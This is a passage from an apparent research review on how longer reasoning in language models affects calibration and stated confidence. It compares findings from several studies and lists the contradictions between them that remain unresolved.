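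Kamath and colleagues read 100 chains of reasoning and found that 90 explicitly considered alternative outcomes. Yet the models rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale, where many human ratings fell. This bears on the slow-thinking explanation because it shows that, at least on this task, considering alternatives is not enough to produce moderate judgments.

The models also tended to reason longer about pairs on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3. Uncertain questions may therefore produce both the longer reasoning chains and the lower confidence that Guan and colleagues found together.

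Lacombe and colleagues claim that longer reasoning worsens calibration. Hobor and colleagues ran a conceptual test of this claim and found no such effect on the share of ranges that contained the true value. But Lacombe and colleagues measured a different outcome, how strongly a model rated scientific evidence compared with experts, so the new result neither confirms nor refutes theirs.

### Contradictions that remain

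The best-known conflict comes mostly from comparing different measures, and both findings can be true. Fu and colleagues showed that reasoning raises answer probability in chat models, and Yoon and colleagues showed that long reasoning can lower stated confidence in reasoning models.

Four disagreements are harder to remove:

- **Stated confidence in wrong answers.** It fell with reasoning in the study by Podolak and Verma, but rose with effort in the one by Mei and colleagues, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning, and their wrong answers came from different questions at each budget. Mei and colleagues started from low effort and followed only questions that the model always got wrong. Tracking the same questions from no reasoning to a large budget would show whether confidence falls and then rises.
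- **Agreement between runs.** Reasoning made it a better guide to errors in most of the tests by Welch and colleagues and a slightly worse one in Althoubi's. Althoubi's models wrote out some working even with reasoning off, so moderate reasoning may help and long reasoning may undo part of the gain. Nobody in either study compared direct answers, short reasoning and long reasoning in one model.
- **The effect of more effort on certainty.** Ranges grew wider in the study by Hobor and colleagues, which means less certainty, while confidence figures rose in the one by Mei and colleagues. The models and questions differed, and a model may also treat a range and a percentage differently. Asking one model for both on the same questions would separate these explanations.
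- **The format of stated confidence.** On NonambigQA, most of the reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested had a lower ECE than their chat counterparts when they chose a band, but not when they wrote a plain probability. The models, questions and contrast were the same, so none of the explanations above applies.
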